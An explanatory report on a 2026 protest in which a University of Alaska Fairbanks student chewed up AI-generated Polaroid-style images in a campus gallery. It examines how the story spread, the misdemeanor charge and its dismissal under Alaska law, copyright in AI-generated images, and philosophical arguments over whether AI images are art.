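# The 2026 protest in which an Alaska student ate AI-generated art

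## What happened in the University of Alaska Fairbanks gallery

On Tuesday 13 January 2026 Graham Granger, a 19-year-old undergraduate at the University of Alaska Fairbanks (UAF), pulled dozens of small pictures off a wall in the campus art gallery, tore them up and chewed them. Nick Dwyer, a graduate student in the art department, made the pictures with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), and Granger told police that this was why he destroyed them. Police estimated that he ruined at least 57 of the 160 pictures on the wall, according to Lizzy Hahn's *Student arrested for eating AI art in UAF gallery protest*, the first news report of the event, published in the student newspaper The Sun Star. Officers arrested Granger for criminal mischief in the fifth degree, Alaska's lowest property-damage offence, and prosecutors dropped the case on 19 February after a $220 payment to Dwyer. By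 then newsrooms as far away as Italy and India had run the story, relying mostly on the reporting of two student journalists.

### The show and the installation

The gallery is a room in UAF's fine arts building. In January 2026 it held a group show, "This Is Not Awful", by five candidates for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the graduate degree for which Dwyer was studying. The other four were Sarah Dexter, Amy Edler, Iris Sutton and Matthew Wooller. Admission was free and the doors were open on weekdays from eight to five, from 12 to 23 January, with a reception on the evening of the 16th, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *"This Is Not Awful" MFA Art Exhibition* (2026). Granger therefore walked in on the show's second day, before its official opening party. (The same listing has the gallery at an address in the Gruening Building, which seems to be a slip: Granger, Hahn and the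 police all place the event in the fine arts building.)

Dwyer's degree probably didn't depend on the show, although Hahn later described it as his MFA exhibit. UAF's graduate students put on a joint show every year with a new theme. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *The Art of Looking Within*, on the January 2025 edition, distinguishes this annual show from the thesis exhibition that each MFA student must also mount. Four of the five 2026 exhibitors had taken part in the 2025 show. Edler then had her thesis exhibition separately, in the same gallery, in spring 2026, according to Fairbanks Chamber's *"Tear Out of Me This Memory" MFA Thesis Exhibition by Amy Edler* (2026).

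Dwyer had a background in ceramics and was teaching a beginners' ceramics class at the university at the time of the 2026 show. For the previous year's exhibition, he had described his work as digital ceramic art about smartphone addiction and AI's role in people's emotional lives. He told Hahn that he had made art without AI until 2017 or 2018, when he started using it.

Dwyer's installation, "Shadow Searching: ChatGPT psychosis", was named after OpenAI's chatbot and consisted of 160 small Polaroid-style images hung in a tight rectangle of 32 by 5. *Art Student Arrested for Eating AI-Generated Art in Protest* (2026), an article in the art magazine ARTnews, dates the work to 2025 and reports that the wall label credited Dwyer and AI together. The images showed Dwyer, the chatbot, and the two merged. In *Meet the Alaska Student Arrested for Eating an AI Art Exhibit*, an article for the magazine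 The Nation, Dwyer told Colin Warren (2026) that the bot represented his "Jungian shadow", Carl Jung's term for the repressed side of a personality, which is often negative but also creative. He said that he had fallen in love with the chatbot while it was acting as his therapist. He called the experience AI psychosis, an informal name, not a diagnosis, for delusions or similar episodes that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use. His artist's statement said that he had made the work before, during and after that state, and that one of its subjects was the crafting of false memories. The Polaroid format suits that subject because people ordinarily take an instant photograph as proof that somebody stood in front of a camera, which nobody did for these images.

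An image generator is an AI system that produces pictures from a written request, called a prompt. It is trained on a large collection of existing pictures paired with descriptions, adjusting itself until it can connect words with shapes, colours and styles. A person can then type a prompt such as "faded instant photo of a man sitting beside his own shadow" and have a new picture within seconds. If the result is wrong, the person can reword the prompt, or ask for several versions and keep one. Some users stop at the first result, while Jason Allen, whose generated picture won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, said he went through at least 624 prompts. Neither Hahn nor Warren reported how many prompts Dwyer used for his 160 images or how many results he threw away, so an outsider has no good way to judge how much work the installation took.

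### The protest

Granger, a film and performing arts student, told Warren that he had walked a friend to class and had about an hour before his own. He wandered around the fine arts building and ended up in the gallery, where nearly everything impressed him until he came to Dwyer's wall. The University of Alaska Fairbanks (2026) police list the incident in their daily crime log as vandalism at "Fine Arts" between 12:30 and 14:30.

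Granger set his phone to record before he touched anything. *Prosecutors drop case against UAF student*, by the Fairbanks public radio station KUAC, gives the fullest description of the footage. At the start, all 160 images are in place and two water bottles stand on the floor. Within seconds, Granger walks up, yanks an image from the top left of the rectangle, turns to face the camera and takes a bite. He continues for about 21 minutes, stopping now and then to drink.

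Ali Martinez, a student in the gallery, saw him rip up the pictures and push the pieces into his mouth, and compared it to a hot-dog eating contest. In the second half of the recording, people begin to ask him questions. He replies by shaking his head and gesturing, and keeps stuffing images into his mouth. Scraps of paper fall around his feet more and more often. Two UAF police officers appear in the last 30 seconds and escort him out of the frame.

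Hahn narrowly missed all of this. In Alaska Public Media's *A UAF student is out on bail* (2026), she said she was on her way to a pottery class in the same building when she noticed a police car outside. Her editor then messaged the newspaper's staff to ask whether anyone was near the gallery. She went in with her pottery teacher and found torn, chewed bits of Polaroid on the floor. Dwyer was already there and told them that someone had come in and started chewing up his work.

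Police booked Granger into the Fairbanks Correctional Center and kept his phone as evidence. Hahn (2026) reported in *After devouring AI-generated artwork, UAF student arraigned in court* that he was released after six or seven hours. He told Warren that he had expected to spend a day or two there. By Friday 16 January, the date of the opening reception, the display had been restored, and Warren photographed Dwyer standing next to it. The missing images were presumably reprinted from their files, which would explain the quick repair.

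Granger put the recording on YouTube shortly after the case ended, under the title "0 Calories", which refers to his view that AI art has "no substance". He told KUAC that the dismissal had left him freer to talk, and that he had planned to use the footage as a performance piece to keep people talking about AI in art. The video had about 1,700 views when KUAC checked. Granger said he would probably not repeat the protest because it would have less impact, but he left open protesting against AI art in some other way. He also said he had never met Dwyer.

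### How good the evidence is

Police estimated that Granger got through at least 57 images, a figure that appears in almost every account. That would be about 36% of the installation, or a little under two of its five long rows. At an even pace over the full 21 minutes, he would have got through one image every 22 seconds. His pace was probably uneven, though, and Martinez may have been watching during one of the faster stretches.

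The police counted the images that were ruined, not the number Granger swallowed. The best evidence for the latter is his own account. He told Warren that he swallowed some and was mostly spitting by the end, which fits with Hahn's photographs of chewed scraps on the floor. The video is unlikely to show exactly how many he swallowed because the camera was across the room, but it is much better evidence for the order of events and how long they took. The police count could also be checked by comparing the wall in the first and last frames.

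Martinez is the only bystander whom the press named and quoted. Her account is useful for how Granger ate the pictures, but she did not say how many he ate. Her best-known line is that Granger was shoving the pictures in "as much as he could" in Hahn's story, but "as fast as he could" in Warren's. The difference is minor, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact wording of quotations in these reports. Hahn saw the aftermath and heard what Dwyer said in the gallery, but relied on the police, Martinez and Granger for the rest.

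Warren, who interviewed Granger for The Nation, is also editor in chief of The Sun Star and therefore Hahn's editor. Nearly all the other coverage relies on these two reporters' accounts, which came from the same student newsroom, so agreement among other outlets is mostly not independent confirmation. There is no sign that either reporter got anything important wrong, and the police log and the video support their accounts of where the protest happened and broadly how it unfolded.

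Granger's account is the only source for the hour before the recording. He spoke to Warren on the day of his arraignment, with the charge still pending, so his account should be checked against the footage where they overlap. When Warren asked whether the act had been unpremeditated, Granger answered that he "didn't know about the exhibit before that day". Many readers took this to mean more than it says. VICE's *This Guy Got Angry at an AI Art Exhibit* presented the act as a spur-of-the-moment outburst, which is hard to reconcile with a phone already recording and two bottles of water within reach. Setting up the phone first shows that he had decided what to do at least a few minutes ahead. But a student with an hour to spare could have made all these preparations on the spot, and the show had opened only the day before. The phone and bottles are therefore evidence that he prepared inside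 the building that day, but not that he planned the act earlier.

### How the story spread, and what went wrong on the way

Hahn's first report appeared within days of the arrest, and other outlets quickly picked it up. The gaming and internet-culture site Dexerto published *Student arrested after eating AI art and 'ruining' display* on 16 January. ARTnews followed by 17 January, taking the details of the charge from the Alaska Court System. It also tried to reach both students, the university and the campus police, none of whom replied immediately. The technology site Futurism published Tangermann's *Furious Protestor Tears AI-Generated Art Off Wall of Exhibit*, based on the Sun Star story. On 19 January, the day before Granger's first court date, the London art company HENI (2026) covered the case in its newsletter, and the Italian art magazine Finestre sull'Arte published *US, student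 eats artwork to protest artificial intelligence* in an automatic English translation. The New York Post also covered the story, and NDTV's *US Man Eats Another Student's AI Artwork In Protest, Detained By Police* relayed the Post's reporting to readers in India.

Warren's interview with Granger appeared on 22 January and prompted a second round of coverage, because outlets could now quote the protester. Futurism and ARTnews both returned to the subject, Futurism in Tangermann's *Man Explains Why He Shredded Up an AI-Generated Art Exhibit* and ARTnews in *Alaska College Student Arrested for Eating AI Artwork Speaks Out* (2026). Granger told Warren that he had wanted to reach the campus and had not expected the story to spread beyond it. He said that a Russian newspaper had contacted him, as had friends he hadn't spoken to in years. Hahn, a senior close to graduating, was just as surprised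 that her pictures spread. Some Alaskan outlets were slower than the foreign ones. The Alaska Current published *University of Alaska Fairbanks student arrested after eating AI art* (2026) on 26 January, and KUAC ran Hahn's second story, *UAF student makes first court appearance after eating AI-generated artwork* (2026), on 9 February.

The most common mistake in accounts of the protest is that Granger "ate 57 images". The Alaska Current reported that he ate at least that many, and Digital Watch's *Alaska student arrested after eating AI-generated art in protest* (2026) says he ate around 57. The error may well have started in The Sun Star. Hahn wrote in her first article that the images were "ruined", but two photo captions in the paper's second story said they were eaten, and Alaska Public Media reused one of those captions nearly word for word.

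The A.V. Club's *Read this* made the opposite error, reporting that Granger swallowed none of the art because swallowing it would have spoiled the satire. In the interview it recommended, Granger says he did swallow some.

Other errors are smaller. ARTnews called Granger an art student in its first headline and wrote in its second article that the arrest happened "earlier this week", though it had happened the week before. Binnall's *Art Student Arrested for Eating Another Student's AI-Generated Work*, on the website of the American radio programme Coast to Coast AM, wrongly dated the protest to a Thursday and undercounted the installation's images at 150.

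## The criminal charge and why it was dropped

Some of the January coverage also reported that Dwyer had dropped the charges. Warren wrote this on 22 January and The Alaska Current repeated it four days later, both adding that the state was still proceeding with the case. Dwyer couldn't drop the charges himself, because the State of Alaska had brought them and only a prosecutor or a judge could end the case. He could only say whether he wanted a prosecution. Hahn told Alaska Public Media that Dwyer wanted one at first but had changed his mind by the next day, after talking to some of the art professors. The state continued the case for another five weeks.

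### From arraignment to dismissal

At Granger's arraignment on Tuesday 20 January, a week after his arrest, Magistrate Judge Risa Leonard ordered him to stay out of the campus gallery and not to contact Dwyer. He faced one count of criminal mischief in the fifth degree, a class B misdemeanor. Hahn reported that a conviction could have brought a fine of up to $2,000, 25 hours of community work and up to 90 days in jail. A public defender represented him. The court set a pre-trial conference for 5 March and a trial for the week of 16 March. On the day of the arraignment, Granger told Warren that he expected to pay a fine and hoped to avoid serious jail time as a first-time offender.

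The university dealt with Granger separately. At a meeting with its Office of Rights, Compliance and Accountability, he learned that he had to pay Dwyer $220 and would lose his place in "his ceramics class". Hahn doesn't specify whose class that was, but she immediately adds that Dwyer was teaching beginners' ceramics, so Granger had probably enrolled in Dwyer's course. Granger's statement that they had never met could still be true if the course had barely started. Neither Hahn nor KUAC mentions a suspension or any other university penalty.

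On 3 February the defence asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to KUAC, Dwyer had signed a sworn statement that a $220 payment from Granger was a sufficient penalty. The university had set the same sum, and Hahn's article reporting that figure seems to have come out a few days before the motion. There was probably only one payment, which began as a university sanction and then became the basis for ending the criminal case.

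The judge never ruled on the motion because the Fairbanks District Attorney's Office dismissed the charge on 19 February, two weeks before the pre-trial conference. District Attorney Joe Dallaire told KUAC that his office had talked with Dwyer several times about how he wanted to proceed. Dallaire also pointed to the motion and the affidavit, and said that what victims say is "critical" to the office's decisions. The decision was the office's, but Dwyer's change of mind seems to have strongly influenced it.

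The charge was dropped, so Granger was not convicted. In the January interview, Warren asked whether he had any regrets "now that you have a criminal record", and Granger answered that he didn't regret having one. At that point he had been arrested and the charge was still pending.

### What the state would have had to prove

Section 11.46.486 of the Alaska Statutes defines the offence. FindLaw's *Criminal mischief in the fifth degree* lists three kinds of conduct. The one that fits Granger is intentionally damaging someone else's property, in an amount less than $250, with no right to do so and no reasonable ground to believe in such a right. The other two are riding in a stolen vehicle and tampering with someone's property, either recklessly or to cause substantial inconvenience. Tampering requires no dollar amount.

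Prosecutors would have found most of the charge easy to prove. The pictures belonged to Dwyer, Granger had told the police why he destroyed them, and officers had a phone with 21 minutes of video on it. The amount of damage wouldn't have helped Granger, because the offence sets a maximum but no minimum.

The more serious versions of the charge depend on the amount of damage. Intentional damage of $250 or more but less than $750 is a class A misdemeanor, according to WomensLaw's *Criminal mischief in the fourth degree*, and can bring up to a year in jail. At $750 or more, the offence is a felony.

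If the $220 was a price for the 57 images that police counted as ruined, each image was worth about $3.86. At that rate, eight more would have taken the damage past $250 and raised Granger's charge to the next degree, a class A misdemeanor. All 160 would have come to about $618, well within that more serious offence but still below the felony line. This is only an illustration, because neither Hahn nor KUAC reports how the university arrived at $220. It could have been a bill for printing and materials, or a round figure that someone thought fair. The police also counted "at least" 57 images, so the true number may be a little higher and the price per image a little lower.

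In *Willett v. State* (1992), the Alaska Court of Appeals held that prosecutors may measure property damage by either the cost of repair or the loss in market value, as long as the repair cost doesn't materially exceed what the property was worth before the damage. The defendant had thrown a rock through a car's windshield and then fought with the driver until the car rolled over an embankment. The state put the repairs at about $1,500, and he argued that it should have shown how much market value the car had lost. In a footnote, the court quoted a legal commentary that makes an exception for things with a special value to their owner, such as a family portrait that nobody else would buy.

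The simplest measure of the damage to Dwyer's images would have been the cost of printing 57 small pictures and hanging them again. The time he spent making them would hardly have counted, because he presumably still had the files. The same would be true of a photographer who shot every frame by hand and kept the negatives. The damage was cheap to repair because the work could be reprinted, regardless of whether AI made it.

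### The burning basket in Homer

An earlier Alaska case under the same section involved a work that nobody could reprint. Every September, volunteers in the town of Homer build a large basket on the beach, leave notes and mementoes on it for people they have lost, and burn it at sundown. In 2015 an 18-year-old attacked the basket twice before the ceremony. On the first night he set it on fire by shooting flares into it, but a bystander put the fire out. On the second night, after the artists had repaired it, he tied it to his truck with a tow line and drove off, tearing it to pieces. Volunteers rebuilt it the same day.

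He pleaded guilty to fifth-degree criminal mischief on 15 December 2015, according to Homer News' *Burning basket vandal pleads guilty* (2015). Mavis Muller, the artist who leads the project, told the court that he had destroyed the "most magnificent masterpiece of my career" and objected to such a minor charge. The prosecutor, Nicholas Torres, found the basket hard to value, calling it "priceless" but adding that "then you look at the cost of materials".

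That remark by one prosecutor doesn't establish a statewide policy, but it fits the rule in *Willett*. Prosecutors in Homer chose the lowest property-damage offence for a handmade sculpture that dozens of people had built as a memorial, so the low charge against Granger in Fairbanks is poor evidence that the state thought less of Dwyer's pictures because AI had helped to make them.

Homer News reported that the offence covered property worth less than $50, and Muller took that as an insult to the basket. The figure was probably out of date, because the legislature has raised the limit to $250 since *Willett*, most likely in 2014, the year before the case about the basket. Muller's complaint about measuring art by its materials doesn't depend on which figure applied.

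The Homer defendant fared worse than Granger. He received 80 hours of community work, a year's probation and an order to write a letter of apology. He also had to pay restitution in an amount Muller would determine, so the low charge did not settle what he owed her. The judge suspended the imposition of sentence, so the defendant could later apply to have the conviction removed from his record. He had attacked the basket twice, at night, with flares and a truck. Muller came to court to say that the charge was too light, while Dwyer signed an affidavit supporting an end to the case against Granger.

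### Civil compromise, and why this wasn't one

Dwyer's affidavit cited an Alaska law on civil compromise (Alaska Statutes 12.45.120 to 12.45.140), which can end some misdemeanor cases once the injured person confirms in writing that they have been compensated. According to a bill analysis from the Alaska Legislature (1987), the court may dismiss the case if "the defendant pays the victim money in recompense". Justia's *Compromise and Satisfaction* (2025) lists all three sections of the law as still in force.

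The first section limits the procedure to misdemeanors for which the victim could also sue. FindLaw's *Authority to compromise misdemeanors for which victim has civil action* lists exceptions, including crimes against police officers and judges on duty, crimes committed "riotously" (in a riot) or "larcenously" (as part of a theft), and crimes against a spouse or other member of the household. Granger's case seems to have qualified easily, since Dwyer could have sued him for the cost of the pictures and none of the exceptions obviously applies to his protest.

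The second section, reproduced in Touch N' Go's *Acknowledgment of Satisfaction By Injured Party*, sets out the steps. Before trial, the victim appears in court and acknowledges in writing that they have received satisfaction for the injury. The defendant pays any costs. The court may then dismiss the case, which bars another prosecution for the same crime. The third section prohibits compromising a crime in any other way.

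A civil compromise takes effect only when a judge approves it, and the judge is free to refuse. Alaska's Court of Appeals made this clear in 2021 in *State v. Azzarella*, an assault case (the opinion is on FindLaw). Prosecutors had reduced felony charges to misdemeanors, and the defence filed a notice of civil compromise two days later. The next day, before any judge had considered the compromise, a grand jury indicted the defendant on the original felonies. He argued that filing the notice had completed the deal and that the state could no longer prosecute him. The court disagreed because no judge had approved the compromise.

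By that standard there was no civil compromise in Granger's case, because there was a payment, an affidavit and a motion, but no order. The case ended under a different rule in the Alaska Court System's *Rules of Criminal Procedure*, which lets a prosecutor end a prosecution at once by filing a dismissal. The prosecutor needs no one's permission unless the trial has begun, in which case the defendant must consent.

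Judges and prosecutors don't always agree about civil compromises. In 2024, over the objections of the district attorney's office, a California judge approved one for the boxer Ryan Garcia, who had paid a hotel about $15,000 for damage (Los Angeles Times, 2024). In Fairbanks the prosecutors wanted the same outcome as the defence and dropped the charge before the judge acted.

The difference was mostly theoretical for Granger, but for a few months it left him open to a second prosecution. A judge's order would have protected him from one permanently, while a prosecutor's dismissal generally doesn't. An Alaska statute makes some misdemeanor dismissals final, but the Alaska Court of Appeals read it narrowly in *Schouten v. State* (2003). In that case, a magistrate had dismissed charges against two hunters accused of taking a moose out of season because nobody from the state appeared, and the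 state charged them again four days after the hearing. The court allowed the new charges because the statute covers only defendants whose cases go through a grand jury, which misdemeanor cases now rarely do.

Alaska's deadline for bringing a defendant to trial did protect Granger. The state has 120 days from serving the charge. If prosecutors drop a charge and file it again, the 120 days still count from when they served the original charge, as the Alaska Court of Appeals explained in *State v. Andreanoff* (2016). Otherwise they could avoid the deadline by repeatedly dismissing and refiling. If Granger received the charge between his arrest and his arraignment, the 120 days ran out between 13 and 20 May 2026. Some periods don't count towards the total, possibly including the 16 days when the defence motion was pending, so the deadline could have fallen in early June. A new charge in December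 2026 would almost certainly come too late.

Granger therefore posted his video of the protest when the state could still, in principle, charge him again. The risk was small. The police already had his phone, so the video gave prosecutors no new evidence, and the victim had sworn that he was satisfied.

### Whether it mattered that AI made the pictures

The use of AI made no difference in the criminal case. The statute protects "property of another" regardless of who or what produced it. Dwyer owned the paper on the wall, just as he would have owned a poster from a shop. Owning an object is also separate from owning the copyright in the picture on it, so Granger would have had no defence even if the images had no copyright.

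Authorship could have mattered in a civil lawsuit. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 (17 U.S.C. § 106A) gives some artists a right to protect their work from destruction, even after they have sold it. They can sue over the intentional destruction of a work "of recognized stature", and over deliberate mutilation that would harm their honour or reputation. The act covers paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and some photographs, if they exist as a single copy or in a signed and numbered edition of no more than 200. It excludes works that copyright doesn't protect.

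Dwyer is not known to have made such a claim, and it would have been hard to win. His work was a student piece on the second day of its exhibition, so it had had little time to gain recognised stature. The pictures were back on the wall within three days, so a court might also have doubted that they were single copies. Dwyer would first have had to show that copyright protected the images at all.

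American copyright law requires a human author. The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler brought after the US Copyright Office refused to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". Thaler said his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", had made the picture on its own. A federal appeals court sided with the Copyright Office in 2025, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). Prosecutors had dropped the charge against Granger 11 days earlier. The appeals ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court can still take up human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

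Thaler's case doesn't settle Dwyer's position, because Thaler claimed no creative part in the picture, while Dwyer's wall label credited him and AI together. The lawsuit of Jason Allen, the Colorado State Fair prizewinner, is a closer comparison. In that case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the U.S. Copyright Office's *US reply brief and cross motion for summary judgment* (2026), filed three days after the protest in Fairbanks, argues that the image Allen got from the generator Midjourney "is not copyrightable", although he wrote the prompts and picked his favourite result. The case was still pending in a federal court in Colorado on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). If the government's view prevails, Dwyer would probably have no copyright in any single image that came straight from a prompt. He might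 still have one in whatever he added himself, such as the selection and arrangement of the 160 images on the wall.

Granger's reason for destroying the pictures would not have been a defence either. Under the statute, a person commits the crime if he intentionally damages someone else's property with no right to do so and no reasonable ground to believe he has one. Believing that AI art doesn't belong in a gallery gives nobody a right to remove it. When Granger told police that he destroyed the images because AI had generated them, he also confirmed his intent, which a prosecutor has to prove. The constitutional right to free speech would have protected him if he had protested with a placard, but it doesn't extend to destroying someone else's property. Protesters sometimes plead necessity, the defence that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm and had no lawful way to prevent it. Granger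 had lawful ways to object to the university's AI policy, and he used one a week later when he spoke to the student senate.

A motive can still influence how severely a prosecutor or judge treats a case. Dallaire's statement, as KUAC reported it, mentions only Dwyer's wishes and the compromise, not protest or AI. A California judge gave similarly ordinary reasons in 2025 for dismissing a protest vandalism case at the University of California, Davis. The judge cited the defendants' willingness to pay restitution and their lack of a criminal record, according to the Yolo County District Attorney's Office, which had opposed the dismissal.

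## What the two artists and local critics argued

The two students and other Fairbanks artists argued in interviews about whether pictures made with AI belong in an art gallery. Granger gave most of his reasons on the day of his arraignment, when he already knew that the story had spread abroad. Dwyer said less, and Warren and Hahn quote him only briefly. The interviews are good evidence of how both men wanted people to understand them, but weaker evidence of what Granger was thinking when he pulled the first picture off the wall.

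### Effort and process

Granger objected mainly to the lack of effort, telling Warren that, as an artist himself, he found it "insulting" to see something of "such little effort" among pieces he admired. He seems to be arguing that a work deserves a place in a show partly because of the effort its maker put in, and that Dwyer's pictures took too little to hang beside the others.

Like any visitor, he couldn't tell how much effort the work had taken. Hahn said in KUAC's *A University of Alaska Fairbanks student is out on bail* (2026) that Dwyer had put "a lot of time and effort" into it, although she was presumably relying on what he told her.

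Art history also counts against the idea that art needs much effort. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp (by most accounts) submitted a urinal, signed "R. Mutt" and titled "Fountain", to an exhibition in New York. It was one of his readymades, ordinary manufactured objects that he turned into art by choosing them. The organisers had promised to accept every work whose artist paid the fee, but they kept this one out of the show area. Art historians now treat it as a landmark. The philosopher Anthony Cross, in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, argues that if "Fountain" counts as art, so should the picture that won Jason Allen his prize at the Colorado State Fair.

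But Duchamp's example helps Dwyer only on the question of whether the pictures are art. "Fountain" is famous because of what it meant to submit a urinal to that exhibition in 1917, and an artist who did the same today would get little credit. Cross takes a more useful question from Denis Dutton, a philosopher who wrote about forgery and asked what the artist has achieved. A forger achieves something different from what the buyer thinks. Dwyer's wall label credited AI, so he wasn't passing the pictures off as photographs or as his own handiwork, and a visitor could judge him on what he had done.

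A visitor could still judge the work poor. Vlaad (2026), in a doctoral thesis at Queen's University in Canada, argues that some AI-generated images meet contemporary definitions of art, and that it makes more sense to call the popular ones bad art than to deny that they are art. Granger's complaint about effort would still apply if the work were called bad art, but it would be a much weaker reason for removing anything, because people expect some of the work in student shows to be bad.

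The American artist Sol LeWitt, in *Paragraphs on Conceptual Art* (1967), gave the best-known defence of art that takes little manual work. He wrote that in conceptual art the idea matters most and the execution is "a perfunctory affair". He later became famous for wall drawings that other people made from his written instructions, which is similar to writing a prompt. He also recommended repeating a simple unit so that the arrangement becomes the point. Dwyer's grid of 160 small images fits that description well.

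In other ways LeWitt's views fit Dwyer's work poorly. LeWitt wanted artists to make their decisions beforehand and as few as possible afterwards, to keep taste and whim out of the work. Someone who keeps generating pictures until one looks right is doing the opposite. LeWitt also wanted conceptual art to be "emotionally dry", while Dwyer's subject was falling in love with a chatbot. LeWitt complained that some artists "confuse new materials with new ideas", and he judged work by whether the idea was good. Dwyer's idea, fake snapshots of a relationship that no camera could have recorded, is at least a clear one, and AI suits it better than paint would.

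Granger's stronger argument was that how an artist makes a work often matters more than the finished product. He said that if the process is "just typing a prompt in", the result takes away from other artists' accomplishments and commercialises the product at the expense of the practice. LeWitt would have agreed with the premise, since he thought an artist's sketches, failed works and conversations were sometimes more interesting than the final piece.

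But the premise may favour Dwyer. Cross distinguishes two ways of looking at AI art. In the usual view, the artist uses AI to produce an image, and the audience judges the image. In the other, the artist's work is the interaction with the AI, and the images document it, as photographs document a performance. Cross compares this with Marina Abramović's "Rhythm 0" (1974), in which the artist laid out 72 objects and let the audience use them on her for six hours. Dwyer's installation fits the second view easily, because its subject was his own long involvement with a chatbot and he made the images before, during and after the episode he described. If so, typing prompts was only part of his process, and the images Granger chewed were records of the rest.

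### Whether anybody made the pictures

After the case ended, Granger told KUAC that art made by AI has no substance "because it's not made by somebody". He had been more careful in January. He told Warren that the work had "zero substance", immediately took that back because it was "a very personal work", then said it lost some of its substance because the artist hadn't made it himself.

Many philosophers agree that an image generator is not an artist. Derek Matravers, in *There's no such thing as AI art*, holds that a picture without an intention behind it isn't art, and that a human artist, unlike an AI, stakes something on each decision. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that creativity requires agency, and that generative AI models some functions of agency without having agency itself. The philosopher Berys Gaut had argued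 that creativity needs "flair" as well as originality and value. Flair means roughly that the maker didn't produce the work by luck or by mechanically following a procedure. Gaut thought this requirement ruled AI out, but Helliwell (2026) argues in *Can AI Create with flair?* that it doesn't.

Granger's conclusion that nobody made the work doesn't follow from the sceptics' view. If the generator isn't an agent, then it didn't make the pictures in the sense that matters here, and Dwyer is the obvious person who did. Holtgrave (2025) makes a similar point about AI in general in *An Agent or a Tool?*, arguing that humans still do the same things as before by different means, and that they see agency in the machine because they lack practical knowledge. On that view, Granger was wrong, but so was Dwyer in describing AI as a collaborator.

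Granger's best reply would be that such pictures have no author. Some philosophers think so, according to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), a survey of the field. Others propose that the user and the system are co-authors, which the survey calls odd when the same people deny that AI can be an author. In *A portrait of the artist as a young algorithm*, Vlaad (2024) argues that people are reluctant to call AI images art because the images have no clear author, and suggests treating the developers and the prompt writer as joint authors.

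*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) separates the judgement that a work is creative from the judgement that a particular person created it. Dwyer has a strong claim to having created the installation, since he took its subject from his own life and wrote the statement that explains it. His claim to any single image is weaker and depends on prompts that nobody has published. The Beijing Internet Court pointed to the plaintiff's detailed prompts when it awarded copyright in an AI-generated image in 2023. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025), which reports that case, doubts that writing prompts or picking from a machine's options is enough to make someone an author. But most of the artists and content creators interviewed for *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026) said ownership belongs to whoever supplied the concept.

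### Criticism

Granger also argued that people must be able to improve art by criticising it, and that AI art is hard to call art because this doesn't work with it. He acknowledged that a person can respond to criticism by changing the prompt and generating more images to choose from, but said this doesn't compare with the criticism "a real piece of art" would receive. This weaker claim, that AI art benefits less from criticism, isn't enough to show that it isn't art.

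The weaker claim has some merit. Cross points out that a photographer can know exactly what a filter will do, while nobody can know exactly what picture a prompt will produce. If a teacher dislikes a shadow, a student who generates a new image may get a better shadow but a different face. But many current tools can redo one part of a picture without changing the rest. A critic could also have asked Dwyer for fewer images or a different order, and he could have made those changes without a generator.

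Granger didn't think his argument was conclusive. He called AI "a very valuable tool" outside the arts, and said somebody will always find a counterpoint because art is subjective at its core. This makes his opinion more reasonable, but it also makes his act harder to defend, because if reasonable people can disagree about whether the pictures were art, one visitor should not have decided for everyone else.

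### Chewing, spitting and tax

Warren asked Granger whether it bothered him that AI companies scrape other artists' work. Granger said it did. It was one reason he spat out the pictures, he explained, since AI "chews up and spits out" other people's art. The argument behind the image is that generators depend on work that companies took without permission, so a picture made with one is partly other people's work and shouldn't hang as the exhibitor's own. (The rest of his explanation was practical. He told Warren that he didn't want to end up spitting paper out in the back of a police car.)

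Dwyer accepted much of this. He told Warren that AI is "a lens" on humanity, and that some people will see it as stealing from artists but it can also look like "an extension of humanity". He also suggested that AI art might be a tax on artists, adding that taxes are nonconsensual and that some people call them theft.

The lens comparison has some support. Cross argues that because generators learn from pictures on the internet, exploring what they produce can teach people about their own ways of seeing. His example is Sofia Crespo's "Critically Extant" (2022), for which Crespo asked a generator for pictures of endangered species. The generator had been trained on so few images of one small Turkish fish that its version didn't look like a fish. The example also shows the limits of Dwyer's phrase, because the lens shows only the parts of humanity that people have put online. Dwyer's own installation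 probably says more about one man and a chatbot than about humanity. Even if a generator is an extension of humanity, it could still be built from work that companies should have paid for.

The tax comparison is weaker. A government spends taxes on services that taxpayers can use, and voters can vote it out. Artists have no vote on what AI companies collect, and the money goes mainly to the companies. One artist interviewed for *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* came closer to a workable version by suggesting that people whose pictures trained a generator might deserve 25 to 30% ownership of its output. That would be a royalty paid to artists rather than a tax on them. How much they are owed depends partly on how often generators reproduce the pictures they were trained on and how much income artists lose.

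### Slashed tyres and the sanctity of the gallery

Dwyer told Warren that the protest "would have been an awesome performance piece" about the problems with AI art, but he objected to the destruction of his work, which he compared to slashing someone's tyres to protest against the oil industry. A driver is only a customer of the oil companies and can't change what they do, so damaging the car punishes the wrong person. Dwyer was likewise a customer of an AI company and had no control over how it trained its models.

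The comparison holds on that point, but it leaves out part of Granger's complaint. Dwyer had put his pictures on public display as art, and Granger objected to their being there, whereas someone who parks a car isn't arguing for oil. Some climate protesters do target cars themselves. The Tyre Extinguishers, who began letting the air out of SUV tyres in Britain in 2022, left leaflets telling owners not to take it personally because the problem was the car. Granger said much the same about Dwyer. Most owners would probably take it personally anyway, and someone whose artwork is torn up has more reason to, especially when it is about the worst period of his life.

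Dwyer also argued that the act "violates the sanctity of the gallery". If visitors may destroy whatever offends them, students will show only work that offends nobody, and a university gallery has little point. This is his strongest argument because it doesn't depend on AI art being any good, and would apply equally to a bad painting. Granger also thought the gallery was special, which is why he didn't want AI pictures in it, but he could have defended it without damaging anything. He could have used the same metaphor by printing his own AI images and eating them in front of Dwyer's wall, though far fewer people would have heard about it.

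The day after the protest, Dwyer sounded less angry than these arguments suggest. "When you make art, you become vulnerable," he told Hahn, adding that the artwork's vulnerability makes it seem more alive. His response to the damage was generous, but it didn't amount to permission.

### Using AI to warn about AI

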